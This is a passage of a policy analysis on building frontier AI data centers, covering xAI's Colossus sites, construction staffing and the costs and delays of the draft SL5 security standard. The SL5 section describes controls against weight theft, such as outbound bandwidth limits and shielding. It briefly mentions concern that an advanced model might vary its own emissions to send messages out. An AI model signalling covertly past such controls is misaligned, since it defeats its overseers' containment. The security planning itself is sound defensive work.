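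Few young AI companies could have financed Colossus alone. xAI had SpaceX's backing from February 2026, and SpaceX raised about $86 billion by selling shares in June. Valor Equity Partners, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, also set up a fund to buy GPUs and lease them to xAI. By March 2026, SpaceX owed about $9 billion under such deals.

xAI has run the Colossus sites itself throughout, so it has had control without always owning everything there. It leased the first building for its first two years, rents most of the power plant, and financed many of the chips through leases. A developer that wants control for security can spread out the cost in the same way.

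### Renting to rivals

In May 2026 SpaceX began leasing much of this capacity to other developers, starting with Anthropic. The first announcement covered all of Colossus 1, and the full contracts also cover Colossus 2. SpaceX said it could support its own models, such as Grok 5, while giving selected customers access to some of its compute (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google followed in June, and Reflection AI, a startup that makes open models, rents chips at Colossus 2.

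Anthropic's and Google's contracts cover roughly 435,000 GPUs, equal to about 56% of the 770,000 that Measured AI counted across the sites in the spring. Measured AI sees the leases partly as an admission that Grok had fallen short. Building quickly had given xAI plenty of compute but not a leading product. About 117 million people used Grok's features in March 2026, compared with roughly a billion a month for ChatGPT, and Musk wrote that month that xAI "was not built right first time around". SpaceX presents the leases as a business in their own right, and at the prices Anthropic and Google agreed to pay, leasing would have been tempting even if Grok had done better. But a developer with enough customers of its own would have had much less compute to lease.

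SpaceX now owns and uses the same halls where Anthropic leases compute, so Anthropic depends on a competitor's staff there. xAI's lawyers told the court in Mississippi that the sites there and across the road run Grok, Claude and Google's Gemini.

### What is known about security

SpaceX has published little about how it protects the sites. Data Center Frontier describes a film crew that got into Colossus 1 after months of arrangements. xAI let the crew record only the part with Supermicro's equipment, then reviewed the footage and had some of it blurred. This shows xAI controls what outsiders see, though the film was also publicity for Supermicro.

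According to Measured AI, the US government said in a filing in the Mississippi case that the newer sites run classified work for the military. A Defense Department official also described a version of Grok in use on Top Secret networks. Classified work has strict requirements, so at least some of xAI's systems have presumably passed a government review. It is unclear which halls or machines any such review covered, or whether the protection extends to the weights of commercial models.

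In its share filing, SpaceX lists foreign governments, criminals and insiders as threats, and model weights as one of the things they might steal. It also warns that its defenses may fail, as companies do in almost every such filing. These statements are not enough to place Colossus on RAND's scale. The speed of construction doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can install or omit guards, locks and monitoring whether it builds quickly or slowly.

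### What another developer could repeat

The cheapest shortcuts are the easiest to copy. Any well-funded developer can look for a large empty building, pay for its own substation and promise to cut its demand when the grid is short of power. Suitable buildings and grid capacity are limited, and Infrastructure Research counts up to 2,179 MW of announced projects around Memphis with no approved connection. But buying a shell for $80 million is a small risk for a site that will hold tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Developers can also buy batteries, which cost around $1 billion for all the Colossus sites.

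xAI's use of temporary turbines is harder to copy. Judge Brown's ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but it gives opponents a strong argument wherever the same federal rules apply. A cautious developer would now get its air permits first. xAI's permit for the permanent Southaven plant came in March 2026, nearly five months after the first cluster at Colossus 2 started. If xAI had waited for it, we estimate that the first 200 MW would have taken more than 12 months instead of eight. xAI would have lost most of its lead over comparable sites, which took 15 months, and installing the permanent turbines could have added to the delay. The delay could also have been shorter, because xAI might have applied sooner if it had needed the permit sooner.

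Musk's other companies gave xAI advantages that few developers can match. Tesla had chips it could divert to xAI and makes the batteries the data centers use, and SpaceX could raise money on a scale that xAI could not. The governor of Mississippi and the federal government also took xAI's side when its neighbors sued, which another developer could not count on.

A developer without these advantages could still build quickly by copying the rest of xAI's approach. With an existing building, chips on order and lawful power, it could probably bring a first 200 MW online in 12 to 15 months. That is slower than xAI but faster than the 24 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for half as much capacity. Later clusters should take less time because the crews and much of the equipment would already be there.

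## Staffing a self-owned site

A developer that copies xAI's shortcuts still has to find the people to carry them out. It needs its own team to plan the site, buy equipment and negotiate with suppliers; builders, especially electricians and pipefitters; and permanent staff to run the power and cooling and repair the hardware around the clock.

When Anthropic announced its Texas and New York data centers with Fluidstack in November 2025, it expected the $50 billion project to create about 2,400 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $50 billion pays for about 1.2 GW, so the project would create about 650 permanent jobs per gigawatt. Companies have a reason to overstate job numbers, since jobs help win over local officials, but even these numbers are small for a $50 billion project.

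Wages are a small cost too. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Van Berkel (2026) estimates that labor for a 1 GW site on the ground costs $100 million to $200 million a year. Chips and buildings cost about $8.8 billion a year on the earlier estimate, so doubling everyone's pay would add only 1–2% to annual costs. The owner may still struggle to hire enough people before the chips arrive.

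### The team that plans and buys

OpenAI was building a data center team by early 2025. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that the company was seeking people to choose sites, plan equipment purchases and lead construction. OpenAI also hired data center engineers from xAI, according to The Information. *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the company split the team into groups for design, partnerships with cloud and chip companies, and operations. By then OpenAI was moving toward leasing more of its capacity from cloud companies.

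The team soon lost many of its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) named three people who left Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, in April. The infrastructure chief, Keith Heyde, also left during the year. Chris Malone, the head of data centers, left in August after 18 months in the job (Oladimeji, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes*). The Abilene campus still kept growing, probably because Crusoe was building it and Oracle owned the chips. An owner that lost the same people halfway through its first campus would have had no such partners to continue the work.

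Anthropic has hired mainly from Google. Winnie Leung, its head of data center infrastructure, spent more than 20 years at Google, and Brett Rogers spent six years building Google's data centers, according to The Decoder. Construction Digital's *Why has Anthropic Hired Google Leader in Data Centre Push?* also lists a design lead, an electrical lead and a security engineer with 20 years at Google. Google's head of data center design joined Anthropic in October 2026 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic*).

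An owner would need these skills, though Anthropic is using them on leased sites. Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* described Anthropic's plan in June to lease data centers and operate them itself, with preliminary agreements for more than 1 GW. A developer can hire experienced staff before it builds anything, but it has to recruit them from a few large companies, and rivals can then hire them away.

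### Electricians and pipefitters

The United States had 821,000 electricians in 2025, with median pay of $63,190 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau expects 75,900 more jobs by 2035, or about 7,600 a year. Electricians train through apprenticeships, so higher pay this year will not produce many more of them by next year. For now, data centers mostly hire electricians away from other work.

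Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reports that contractors who work on houses cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on data centers, factories and offices added 80,600. The accounting firm KPMG found that pay rose 6.7% at nonresidential electrical contractors in the year to early 2026, compared with 2.6% at residential ones, the widest gap since at least 2000.

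Local competition can be much fiercer. An electrician in Abilene told CNBC that one company had lost 42 people in a day, and that data centers paid at least three times what he could pay. 凤凰网's *一天挖走42名电工、开出三倍高薪* (2026), a Chinese account of the CNBC report, notes that he heard the first number secondhand and estimated the second himself. KPMG's data suggest the usual premium is far smaller. The Chinese account also cites a figure from the jobs site ZipRecruiter that recruitment of welders and pipefitters rose 164% in a year.

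Some widely quoted figures overstate how many workers data centers need. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the US construction industry needed 349,000 more workers in 2026, but Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) notes that this covers every kind of building. The group's model also assumes that each extra $1 billion of construction spending creates 3,450 jobs, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, the $13.7 billion spent on the building and power for a 1 GW campus would create about 47,000 jobs, nearly 20 times the number Anthropic announced for a slightly larger project. The model is a poor fit for data centers because much of their construction budget goes to transformers, chillers and other equipment.

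The shortage does delay projects. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis*, 81% of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them, the highest share for any craft. Across all kinds of construction, 42% of firms blamed delays on a lack of workers, compared with 29% that blamed electrical equipment. The association lobbies for more public money for training, so it has an interest in emphasizing the shortage. In the same survey, 37% of firms had cut staff by at least 5% over the year. If demand for other buildings stays weak, more workers may move to data centers.

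A rich developer will usually pay whatever wages are needed to attract workers. Suppose it hires 1,000 electricians for a year at three times the median wage of $63,190. The extra cost is 1,000 × 2 × $63,190 ≈ $126 million, which is less than the $178 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a three-month delay would cost at a 100 MW site. The chief economist of the contractors' association told Osmonbekov that data center developers also pay for overtime, travel, meals and housing to bring in crews from other regions.

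High pay is less effective at attracting workers when a neighboring project also offers it. KPMG found that developers were reserving crews in advance, which favors companies that build continuously and can promise a crew its next job. A developer with only one campus to build can gain that advantage by hiring an established contractor. A tenant avoids the recruiting but still waits if its landlord can't find electricians.

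### Filling every shift

A post staffed around the clock takes 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time people at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. If each person is away for five weeks a year and in training for two, they work 45 × 40 = 1,800 hours. Covering the 8,760 hours in a year then takes 8,760 / 1,800 ≈ 4.9 people. Two half-hour handovers a day raise that to 5.1.

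Even if all 800 of Anthropic's permanent jobs were shift jobs, they would be enough to staff only about 157 posts around the clock, spread across at least two sites. The real number must be lower, because managers and planners mostly work days. A security rule that nobody may work alone would double the staff needed for each post it covered.

Small teams also cope badly with departures. If one of five people leaves, the other four each have to work a quarter more hours until a replacement is ready. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 28% of operators had lost staff to competitors and that 53% struggled to find qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. The share short of electrical skills, which nearby construction projects also need, rose from 25% in 2023 to 38%.

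Most of these operators run conventional data centers, where a typical rack draws about 8 kW, compared with 142 kW for an Nvidia GB300 rack. Donnellan and colleagues expect large AI sites to need more staff and new skills to handle the heat. The survey therefore probably understates how hard it is to staff a large AI site.

Operators have responded by spending more on salaries. In a survey by the Uptime Institute (2025), 55% said they had done so over the past year. Combining 650 jobs per gigawatt with van Berkel's labor costs gives roughly $150,000 to $300,000 per person a year, including benefits and perhaps some contract work.

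### What happens when a site is short of people

Operations staff should be in place for the final tests before the site opens, since they will run the equipment afterwards. OpenAI has advertised for a facilities lead to cover this period, between construction and the arrival of the chips. If the team is incomplete, a finished building may stand idle while the developer hires.

Once the site is running, mistakes can cause outages. Of the operators in the 2026 Uptime survey who had had a serious interruption, 89% said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Power problems were the main cause in 56% of cases, though only 85 operators answered that question. An owner of a 1 GW campus pays about $1 million in capital costs for each hour the whole site is down. A crew working a quarter more hours is more likely to make a mistake, though more staff would not prevent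 every one.

Broken chips are easier to overlook because the rest of the site keeps working. If one in 20 of the campus's 421,000 GPUs develops a fault each year that needs manual repair, technicians face about 58 repairs a day. If they can complete only 50, the backlog grows by eight a day and reaches about 2,900 after a year. Nvidia mounts these GPUs four to a tray, so if each fault takes a whole tray out of service, nearly 11,700 GPUs are idle. At the owner's capital cost of $2.40 per GPU-hour, the idle time costs about $20 million a month, more than van Berkel's highest estimate for the entire site's labor. The failure rate is only an assumption, but even a small shortage of technicians becomes expensive if it lasts.

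### What a lease buys

An experienced operator can move people from a running site to a new one and have new hires train alongside them. It already has written procedures for delicate jobs, such as switching a hall from one power supply to another, and has corrected them after mistakes. It can also share spare parts between sites, whereas a first-time owner has to buy its own spare transformer or risk waiting more than a year for one.

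Landlords also have staffing problems. The Uptime Institute (2025) found that shortages and turnover have long been worse at colocation companies, which rent out space in their data centers, than at companies that run their own, even though the colocation companies offered shorter shifts and more mentoring. Turnover is also a security problem for the tenant, because each replacement is another person with access to the machines.

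A tenant at a dedicated site hands over much of the work, though less of the supervision.

| Work | Owned site | Leased dedicated site |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sites and negotiating | Developer | Developer |
| Construction | Contractors that the developer hires | Contractors that the landlord hires |
| Power and cooling | Developer's shifts, with help from equipment makers | Operator's shifts, with the same help |
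| Chip repair | Developer's technicians | Usually the operator's, with the developer overseeing them |
| Deciding what runs on the chips | Developer | Developer |

OpenAI relies on other companies for construction and operations, an approach it calls "partner-centric", but it still needs people to manage them. It has advertised for a manager to be its main contact with the companies that run its Stargate campuses and to coordinate construction, facilities and hardware installation. It also has its own hardware operations team to keep the machines reliable, according to OpenAI's *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute*.

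Anthropic wants even more control over daily work and has advertised for a hardware operations lead to take responsibility for all physical operations in its data centers, from moving parts to handling emergencies, and to help manage outside partners. A developer that already employs such people has less to learn if it later owns a site, but it would still need to recruit the crews they supervise.

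### Contractors inside an owned building

Owning a site doesn't necessarily keep outsiders away from the owner's models. Large campuses open in stages, so builders keep working beside halls that are already running. At Abilene, this went on for about 14 months after the first two buildings opened. Construction crews also change often. In the contractors' survey, 83% of firms lost at least some of their new field workers within 90 days.

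A self-owned site still needs outside workers after construction ends. The makers of chillers, generators and switchgear often send technicians for major repairs, and a warranty may require it. Chip and network suppliers do the same for faults that the owner's staff can't diagnose. Even xAI rents most of the power plant behind its Colossus sites. An owner can also hire a contractor to run the whole building, but then its compute is no longer self-owned.

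A gigawatt campus can bring this work in-house more easily than a single small building, because it has enough work for several chiller specialists, while the small building can't keep even one busy. Replacing outside technicians in 20 round-the-clock posts would take about 100 employees and cost $15 million to $30 million a year, or less than 0.4% of the campus's yearly capital cost. The owner could save some of that by using its own employees only in the halls that hold the chips and leaving the cooling yard and the power plant to contractors. More than half of operators struggle to hire, so the owner should start recruiting well before the building is finished.

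## What strict security requirements add to a build

The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026 is the most detailed public list of what a builder would have to do to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, which has over 50 participants from AI companies, data center operators, chip suppliers and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The security chief of Fluidstack, which runs sites for Anthropic, is among those named in the draft's acknowledgments. Someone who runs leased sites has therefore been part of the discussion, though this doesn't commit Fluidstack to SL5.

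The draft covers only measures that a developer has to plan years ahead, such as construction and chip design. It adds these to the US government's general catalog of security controls. The SL5 Task Force (2026) last updated the draft, version 0.1, on June 4. The building requirements appear unchanged since March, but the rules for vetting staff have changed.

A building certified to an ordinary security standard won't give a developer the same protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It finds that the standards work well for ordinary data centers but were not written for AI training. For example, outside classified settings, few deal adequately with signals leaking from equipment.

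### Sealed rooms and shielding

Under the draft, any machine with network access to the protected models must be in a "red zone". These zones are built to Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, sound-insulated barrier. Windows are banned unless a safety code requires them, and pipes, ducts and cables must not leave gaps. People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. If an alarm sounds, guards must arrive within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers.

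The rest of the campus is a "black zone" with no network path to the models. It could include the chillers, the power plant and the offices of staff who don't work on the models, which would keep the sealed area much smaller than the campus. But power, cooling and fire protection serve both zones, and Thiergart and colleagues list how to isolate them as an unresolved question. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* also lets the developer choose which parts of the directive to apply. A site that only has to prevent theft of weights and encryption keys needs to apply fewer parts than one that must also prevent sabotage or the theft of research ideas.

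Red zones also need shielding. Computers give off radio waves and their power use varies slightly as they work, and an attacker who measures either can sometimes work out secrets such as encryption keys. The US government's protections against this, called TEMPEST, include metal shielding around the room, equipment that smooths the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and notes that outside researchers struggle to study it because the designs are secret.

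Racks that hold protected models also need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues worry about outside listeners and about an advanced model that varies its own emissions to send messages out. They have not settled whether every enclosure needs the full 100 decibels.

A gigawatt campus on Van Nieuwerburgh's design has about 5,850 racks at $4 million each. If we assume that a shielded enclosure costs 5% as much as the rack inside it, the enclosures would cost about $1.2 billion in total, or just under 3% of the cost of the campus. Each rack turns 142 kW of electricity into heat, so coolant pipes and thick power cables have to pass through the enclosure without letting signals out.

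### A network with no outside connection

The draft divides the protected network into two parts. "Weight enclaves" are the groups of machines that hold a protected model and are used to train, run or study it. A wider network around them is for researchers' computers, lower-risk models and experiments. Neither part may connect to the internet. Incoming data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software checks it for poisoned training data and malicious code, and people review whatever the software flags. The builder therefore needs storage and machines for data that has not yet passed inspection. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet detect such material reliably, so some attacks may still get through.

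Equipment at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. This works because the weights are so large. The time needed to steal them over the network is

t = S / B

where S is the size of the weights and B is the outbound limit. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 0.1 megabytes a second, a thief needs 20 million seconds, or about 230 days. The same limit lets through about 25,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. That is enough for 500 AI coding agents that each send out 50 tokens a second.

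This limit is far too low for a gigawatt campus serving the public. If each of the campus's 421,000 GPUs produced 100 tokens a second for customers, the site would have to send out about 170 megabytes a second. At that rate, an attacker could copy out the weights in just over three hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method only works if the weights are much larger than the output, and that other sites would need different controls. They suggest reducing the output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or sending out only summaries.

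SL5 as drafted therefore suits internal research much better than a product with millions of users. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, says Thiergart's team aims to protect developers' core internal operations. A developer could then cut the cost by building only part of its capacity to SL5. But any model it later copied to an ordinary site to serve customers would lose that protection.

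Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility and may not connect to enclaves at other sites. Staff can carry a finished model between enclaves on encrypted drives, but separate sites can't train one model together, because that requires exchanging data continuously. This conflicts with how some companies now work around power shortages. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how Microsoft links distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train together. A developer that wants SL5 for its largest training run needs enough electricity for the whole run in one place, which makes it harder to find a site.

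Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a red zone must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. The usual rules for secret rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic. On a campus with ten buildings, laying the conduit is much easier while the trenches are still open. Where the wider network links two facilities, the data must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it.

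### Chips and suppliers

The chips have the longest lead time because chipmakers have to include the required security features before they send the final design to the factory. A chip for a weight enclave has to block the surrounding server from accessing its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only approved software, prove its identity and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

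A developer also has little leverage to demand better security from hardware suppliers because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, few companies make the key hardware. Owning the data center doesn't change this. A large tenant that chooses its own chips, as Anthropic does, can press Nvidia or Google as hard as an owner could, and a small owner might still not get what it asks for.

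For other equipment, the developer or its landlord has to keep an inventory of suppliers, hold subcontractors to the security terms and examine critical parts for tampering, such as by X-ray. It should test a sample of the chips before accepting a delivery. IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky. Most electrical equipment already takes over a year to arrive, and these checks could slow purchasing further. A builder that rejects a transformer after delivery may lose its place in the queue for another.

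### Vetted staff who never work alone

In the March draft, anyone without the highest of five clearance levels, including a technician from the chip supplier, needs a constant escort in a red zone. Two authorized people must be present there at all times, and high-risk actions on the computers, such as copying the weights, also require two people.

A second person at each repair would cost little compared with the chips. In the earlier example, a gigawatt campus has 58 chip repairs a day. If each takes two hours, a second person adds 116 hours of work a day, or about 42,000 a year. That is the work of 24 people, who would cost about $4 million to $7 million a year. Guards, escorts and a security office would cost more, but the capital cost of the campus is $8.8 billion a year.

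These people are harder to find and vet. A developer can't get government clearances for them on its own because, according to RAND, a US agency has to sponsor each applicant, who must need classified information for official duties. The March draft therefore describes a private substitute. Applicants fill in a form modeled on the government's, and those seeking the top two levels are also interviewed and supply references. People at the highest level face rules on foreign contacts, travel and later employment.

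Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a determined state, because a company can't consult the government's files. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* now offers two options. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff. This gives the strongest assurance but may need a new law. The second is private vetting, ideally with some information from the government.

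Nobody has published an estimate of how long it would take to vet a whole site's staff. People with the highest clearance also need a new check every 13 months. If 300 people at a site held that clearance, the security office would have to finish more than five checks a week, not counting new hires. The draft allows provisional access, with extra safeguards, while a check is under way. It leaves open how to vet people who aren't US citizens, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring it calls for. The legal uncertainty alone might lead a developer to avoid building in those states.

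### What can wait and what needs ownership

Thiergart and colleagues don't sort their requirements by who owns the building. The nature of the work suggests the following answers.

| Requirement | What it changes | Can it come later? | Does it need ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed rooms and room shielding | Design and construction | Only by emptying the halls | No, if the landlord builds to the tenant's design |
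| Interlocking doors | Construction | Yes, if the entrances have space | No |
| Protected cables | Construction | With difficulty, once the ground is paved | No, but the tenant must control the routes |
| Isolated network and enclaves | Design and operation | The cut-off is quick, a new layout is slow | No, but it needs a sole tenant |
| Secure chips | Procurement | Yes, when the chips are replaced | No |
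| Supplier checks | Procurement | Not fully, for equipment already in place | No, if the landlord shares its records |
| Vetted staff, two at a time | Operation | Yes, as fast as vetting allows | No, but it is much easier with one's own employees |

None of the requirements strictly depends on owning the building. A shared site is a poor candidate, though, because other tenants' staff and equipment would keep bringing outsiders close to the protected halls. The Foundation for American Innovation analyzed only sites with a single owner and a single tenant, and expects the problem to be far more complicated at other sites.

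A dedicated leased site could meet the draft if the contract let the tenant approve the design, inspect the work, see the supplier records and decide who enters. The tenant would also have to take over the management network or bring it inside the red zone, since the landlord couldn't keep a remote connection for maintenance. The operator's technicians would have to accept intrusive checks on behalf of a company that doesn't employ them. Even with all this in writing, the tenant might still have trouble enforcing it. If the landlord skipped an inspection, the tenant could sue, but it couldn't easily move a gigawatt of chips somewhere else.

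A government agency normally approves a room built to ICD 705. Under the draft, the developer's own security chief or site security manager can approve the site, which avoids a wait for government inspectors. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know how much assurance this gives. At a leased site, the person who approves it should at least work for the tenant, because a landlord loses money for every week it delays the opening.

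### What the extra work might cost

There is no public estimate of how much SL5 would add to the cost or construction time of a gigawatt site. Prices for the government's secure offices would be a poor guide, because they don't include cooling for racks that each produce 142 kW of heat.

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI compute across the United States by 2030 and $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. The defenses equal 0.4% of the compute investment. At that ratio, a $41 billion campus would get about $164 million for defenses, or 1.5% of the cost of its buildings. That seems unlikely to pay for sealed and shielded halls, so the $2 billion is probably for security well short of SL5.

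Van Nieuwerburgh's prices imply that the buildings for a gigawatt campus would cost about $11 billion. The table shows the effect of raising that cost by 25%, 50% or 100%, assuming 10% interest. These increases are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Increase in building cost | Extra capital | Share of the $41 billion campus | Yearly cost over 20 years | Yearly cost over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
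| 25% | $2.8 billion | 7% | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 50% | $5.5 billion | 13% | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 100% | $11 billion | 27% | $1.3 billion | $2.9 billion |

Even if security doubled the cost of the buildings, the yearly capital cost of the campus would rise by only about 15%, from $8.8 billion to $10.1 billion, as long as the developer could spread the expense over 20 years. The shielding would last through several generations of chips.

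The last column is for a tenant on a five-year lease. A landlord who doubts that the next tenant will want shielded halls may insist on recovering the whole expense within those five years, and the same security then costs more than twice as much each year. Anthropic has signed some facility leases for 20 years, which would avoid most of this extra cost. A developer that wants strict security should therefore either own the building or commit to it for about as long as an owner would.

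Delays caused by security requirements could cost as much as the extra construction. Based on figures from the Carnegie Endowment model, a three-month delay to a whole gigawatt campus would cost about $1.8 billion, the same as a 16% increase in the cost of the buildings. If the chips were installed before the rooms were approved, the owner would pay about $730 million a month for machines it couldn't use. To avoid this, the security manager should inspect each hall before the racks arrive.

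Few developers will spend this money for their own benefit alone. IAPS argues that private companies underinvest in security because a breach harms their competitors and national security as well as the company itself. This is a reason to fund security publicly, or to build the government-owned sites that Nevo proposes.

### Why retrofitting costs more

Grunewald and Brass Gershovich drew on interviews with and comments from 21 security experts for their IAPS study. They concluded that security is simpler and cheaper when it is part of the original design, and that some features can't be added later. Guo and Tomlinson agree that considering security early lowers the cost of fixing problems, but they give no figures.

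Suppose the 25% of extra building work costs $2.8 billion whether it is done before or after the site opens, and that a retrofit closes each hall for three months. The campus loses a quarter of a year's capacity whether the halls close together or one by one. At $8.8 billion a year, that adds $2.2 billion, making the retrofit 80% more expensive than doing the work before the site opens. A developer short of compute would lose more, because renting replacement chips costs more than owning them. The retrofit would also be a security risk, because builders would be working inside halls that had held the models.

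Replacing every rack on the campus early to install secure chips would cost about $23 billion, far more than any plausible work on the walls. But the owner will replace the racks after about five years anyway. It therefore makes sense to build the rooms, conduit and space for shielding now, run ordinary chips at first, and install secure ones when the first set wears out or becomes outdated. The site wouldn't meet SL5 until then, but the owner would avoid the most expensive kind of retrofit.

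### Why the work has to start now

The task force similarly wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but does not ask them to operate at that level today. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the goal as being able to activate SL5 within three to six months of a decision to do so. That is enough time for a developer to cut outside connections, tighten access and move its researchers to new ways of working, but not to construct a building or design a chip.

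Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site approved in December 2026 would open around the end of 2028. A developer that waited until 2028 to decide would open one in 2030 at the earliest, and a slow grid connection could add years. The researchers who train and study the models would also need practice, because the draft forbids them to write and run code freely inside an enclave. MATS reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, which could expose such problems before anyone depends on real ones.

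The developer would be paying for an option it might never use. If shielded halls added 25% to the cost of the buildings, the option would cost about $0.3 billion a year on a gigawatt campus, and less if only part of the campus had them. That seems a reasonable price for a developer that expects its models to become a priority for foreign intelligence agencies, but it would be a waste for one that expects to stay behind the frontier.

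A bigger problem is that nobody has settled the details. Guo and Tomlinson wrote their draft guideline for NIST, the US government's standards institute, which took public comments on it until September 25, 2026. The guideline is voluntary and covers only the computing environment, meaning the machines, storage, software and user access. It identifies many of the same threats as the SL5 draft, including insiders, tampered hardware and the controllers administrators use to manage servers remotely, but its remedies are looser. It describes a gateway that takes requests from outside users, whereas the SL5 draft would allow no outside connection, and it mentions limits on outgoing data only as an option for some high-security sites.

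NIST has left the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, although builders most need early guidance on these subjects. That work is at least under discussion, since NIST has included facility construction and personnel security among the topics for a workshop. A developer that starts construction in 2027 may have to base its walls, cable routes and floor plans on a draft that does not yet specify how much shielding a rack needs.

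## Whether stricter security would cost a developer ground

A developer that builds to SL5 while its rivals don't could lose ground in three ways. Its money would buy less capacity, its capacity would arrive later, and its researchers might work more slowly inside a closed network. The extra cost is fairly small, but the delay and the slower research may not be. People who argue about security and competition often treat all three as a single loss.

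### The price of security and the price of waiting

The building and power equipment for a 1 GW campus cost $13.7 billion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that strict security adds 20% to this. The premium would be about $2.7 billion, or about $320 million a year over twenty years at 10% interest. That is less than 4% of the campus's yearly capital cost. Anthropic spent almost twice the full $2.7 billion on short-term compute in a single quarter.

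A delay can easily cost as much as the premium. If we scale the Carnegie Endowment's figures from 100 MW to 1 GW, a three-month delay costs $1.8 billion and a six-month delay $3.5 billion. The premium therefore equals the cost of a four- to five-month delay. If the developer leased replacement chips at the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June, a delay of about three months would cost as much.

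These comparisons cover only cost, but a developer in a race also cares how much compute it has relative to its rivals. On a fixed budget, a developer that pays $43.7 billion per gigawatt instead of $41 billion can build only about 94% as much capacity (41 / 43.7).

### How far behind a delay leaves a developer

Compute is growing so fast that even a short delay takes away a large share of it. If a developer's capacity doubles every T months and everything it builds arrives d months late, its capacity at any moment is

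share of undelayed capacity = 2^(−d/T)

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single data center had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The trend rests on only ten data points, whose sizes and dates are uncertain, so Epoch AI refitted it 1,000 times with random errors added. In 90% of the results, growth was between 2.3-fold a year (doubling about every ten months) and 5.1-fold a year (doubling about every five months). The table shows, at each rate, a delayed developer's capacity as a share of what it would have had without the delay.

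| Delay | Doubling every 5 months | Every 7 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 66% | 74% | 81% |
| 6 months | 44% | 55% | 66% |
| 12 months | 19% | 30% | 44% |

At the middle rate, a three-week delay reduces a developer's capacity by about 6%, as much as the $2.7 billion premium does. A developer worried about falling behind competitors should therefore accept a much higher construction bill to avoid even a month's delay.

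Epoch AI's trend describes the largest site in the world, whereas a developer's position depends more on its total computing capacity. Other measures give similar growth rates. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time for the world's total AI computing capacity at seven months, and OpenAI's 17-fold growth over two years implies a doubling time of about six months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave an older estimate of nine months for the leading systems.

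The formula also assumes that security delays everything the developer builds. If it delays only a fifth of the fleet by six months, the developer keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 ≈ 91% of its capacity. If it delays half, roughly the share OpenAI used for research and training in 2025, the developer keeps 78%. Anthropic could probably confine a delay to part of its fleet because it has several suppliers. One view in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* is that this gives it more room for error than a smaller developer, although late capacity would still hurt its growth and profit margin.

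But the 91% figure understates the setback if the developer meant to train its next model on the late fifth. The SL5 draft doesn't let separate sites train one model together, so the model would be six months late however much compute the developer had elsewhere. The developer could instead train for longer on a smaller cluster. The second part of *Compute in America*, a series by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research group, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 95 days. On a cluster with 55% of the intended capacity, the same run would take about 172 days. The developer would finish 11 weeks late instead of six months, but the weights would be at the less secure site during training.

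The size of the gap also depends on whether the delay recurs. The formula assumes that every later site is late by the same amount, so the developer stays at 55% indefinitely. If only the first secure site is late, because the builders learn from it, the developer catches up. If security slows the growth of the developer's capacity, the gap keeps widening. A developer whose capacity doubles every eight months while its rivals' doubles every seven has 74% of their capacity after two years and 55% after four.

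A delay caused by stricter security could set a developer back less in the near term. Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several bigger ones should start to open. A secure site the size of Colossus 2 would still be one of the largest in the world if its opening were delayed from late 2026 to early 2027. If it were delayed from late 2027 to early 2028, it would be well behind the largest sites.

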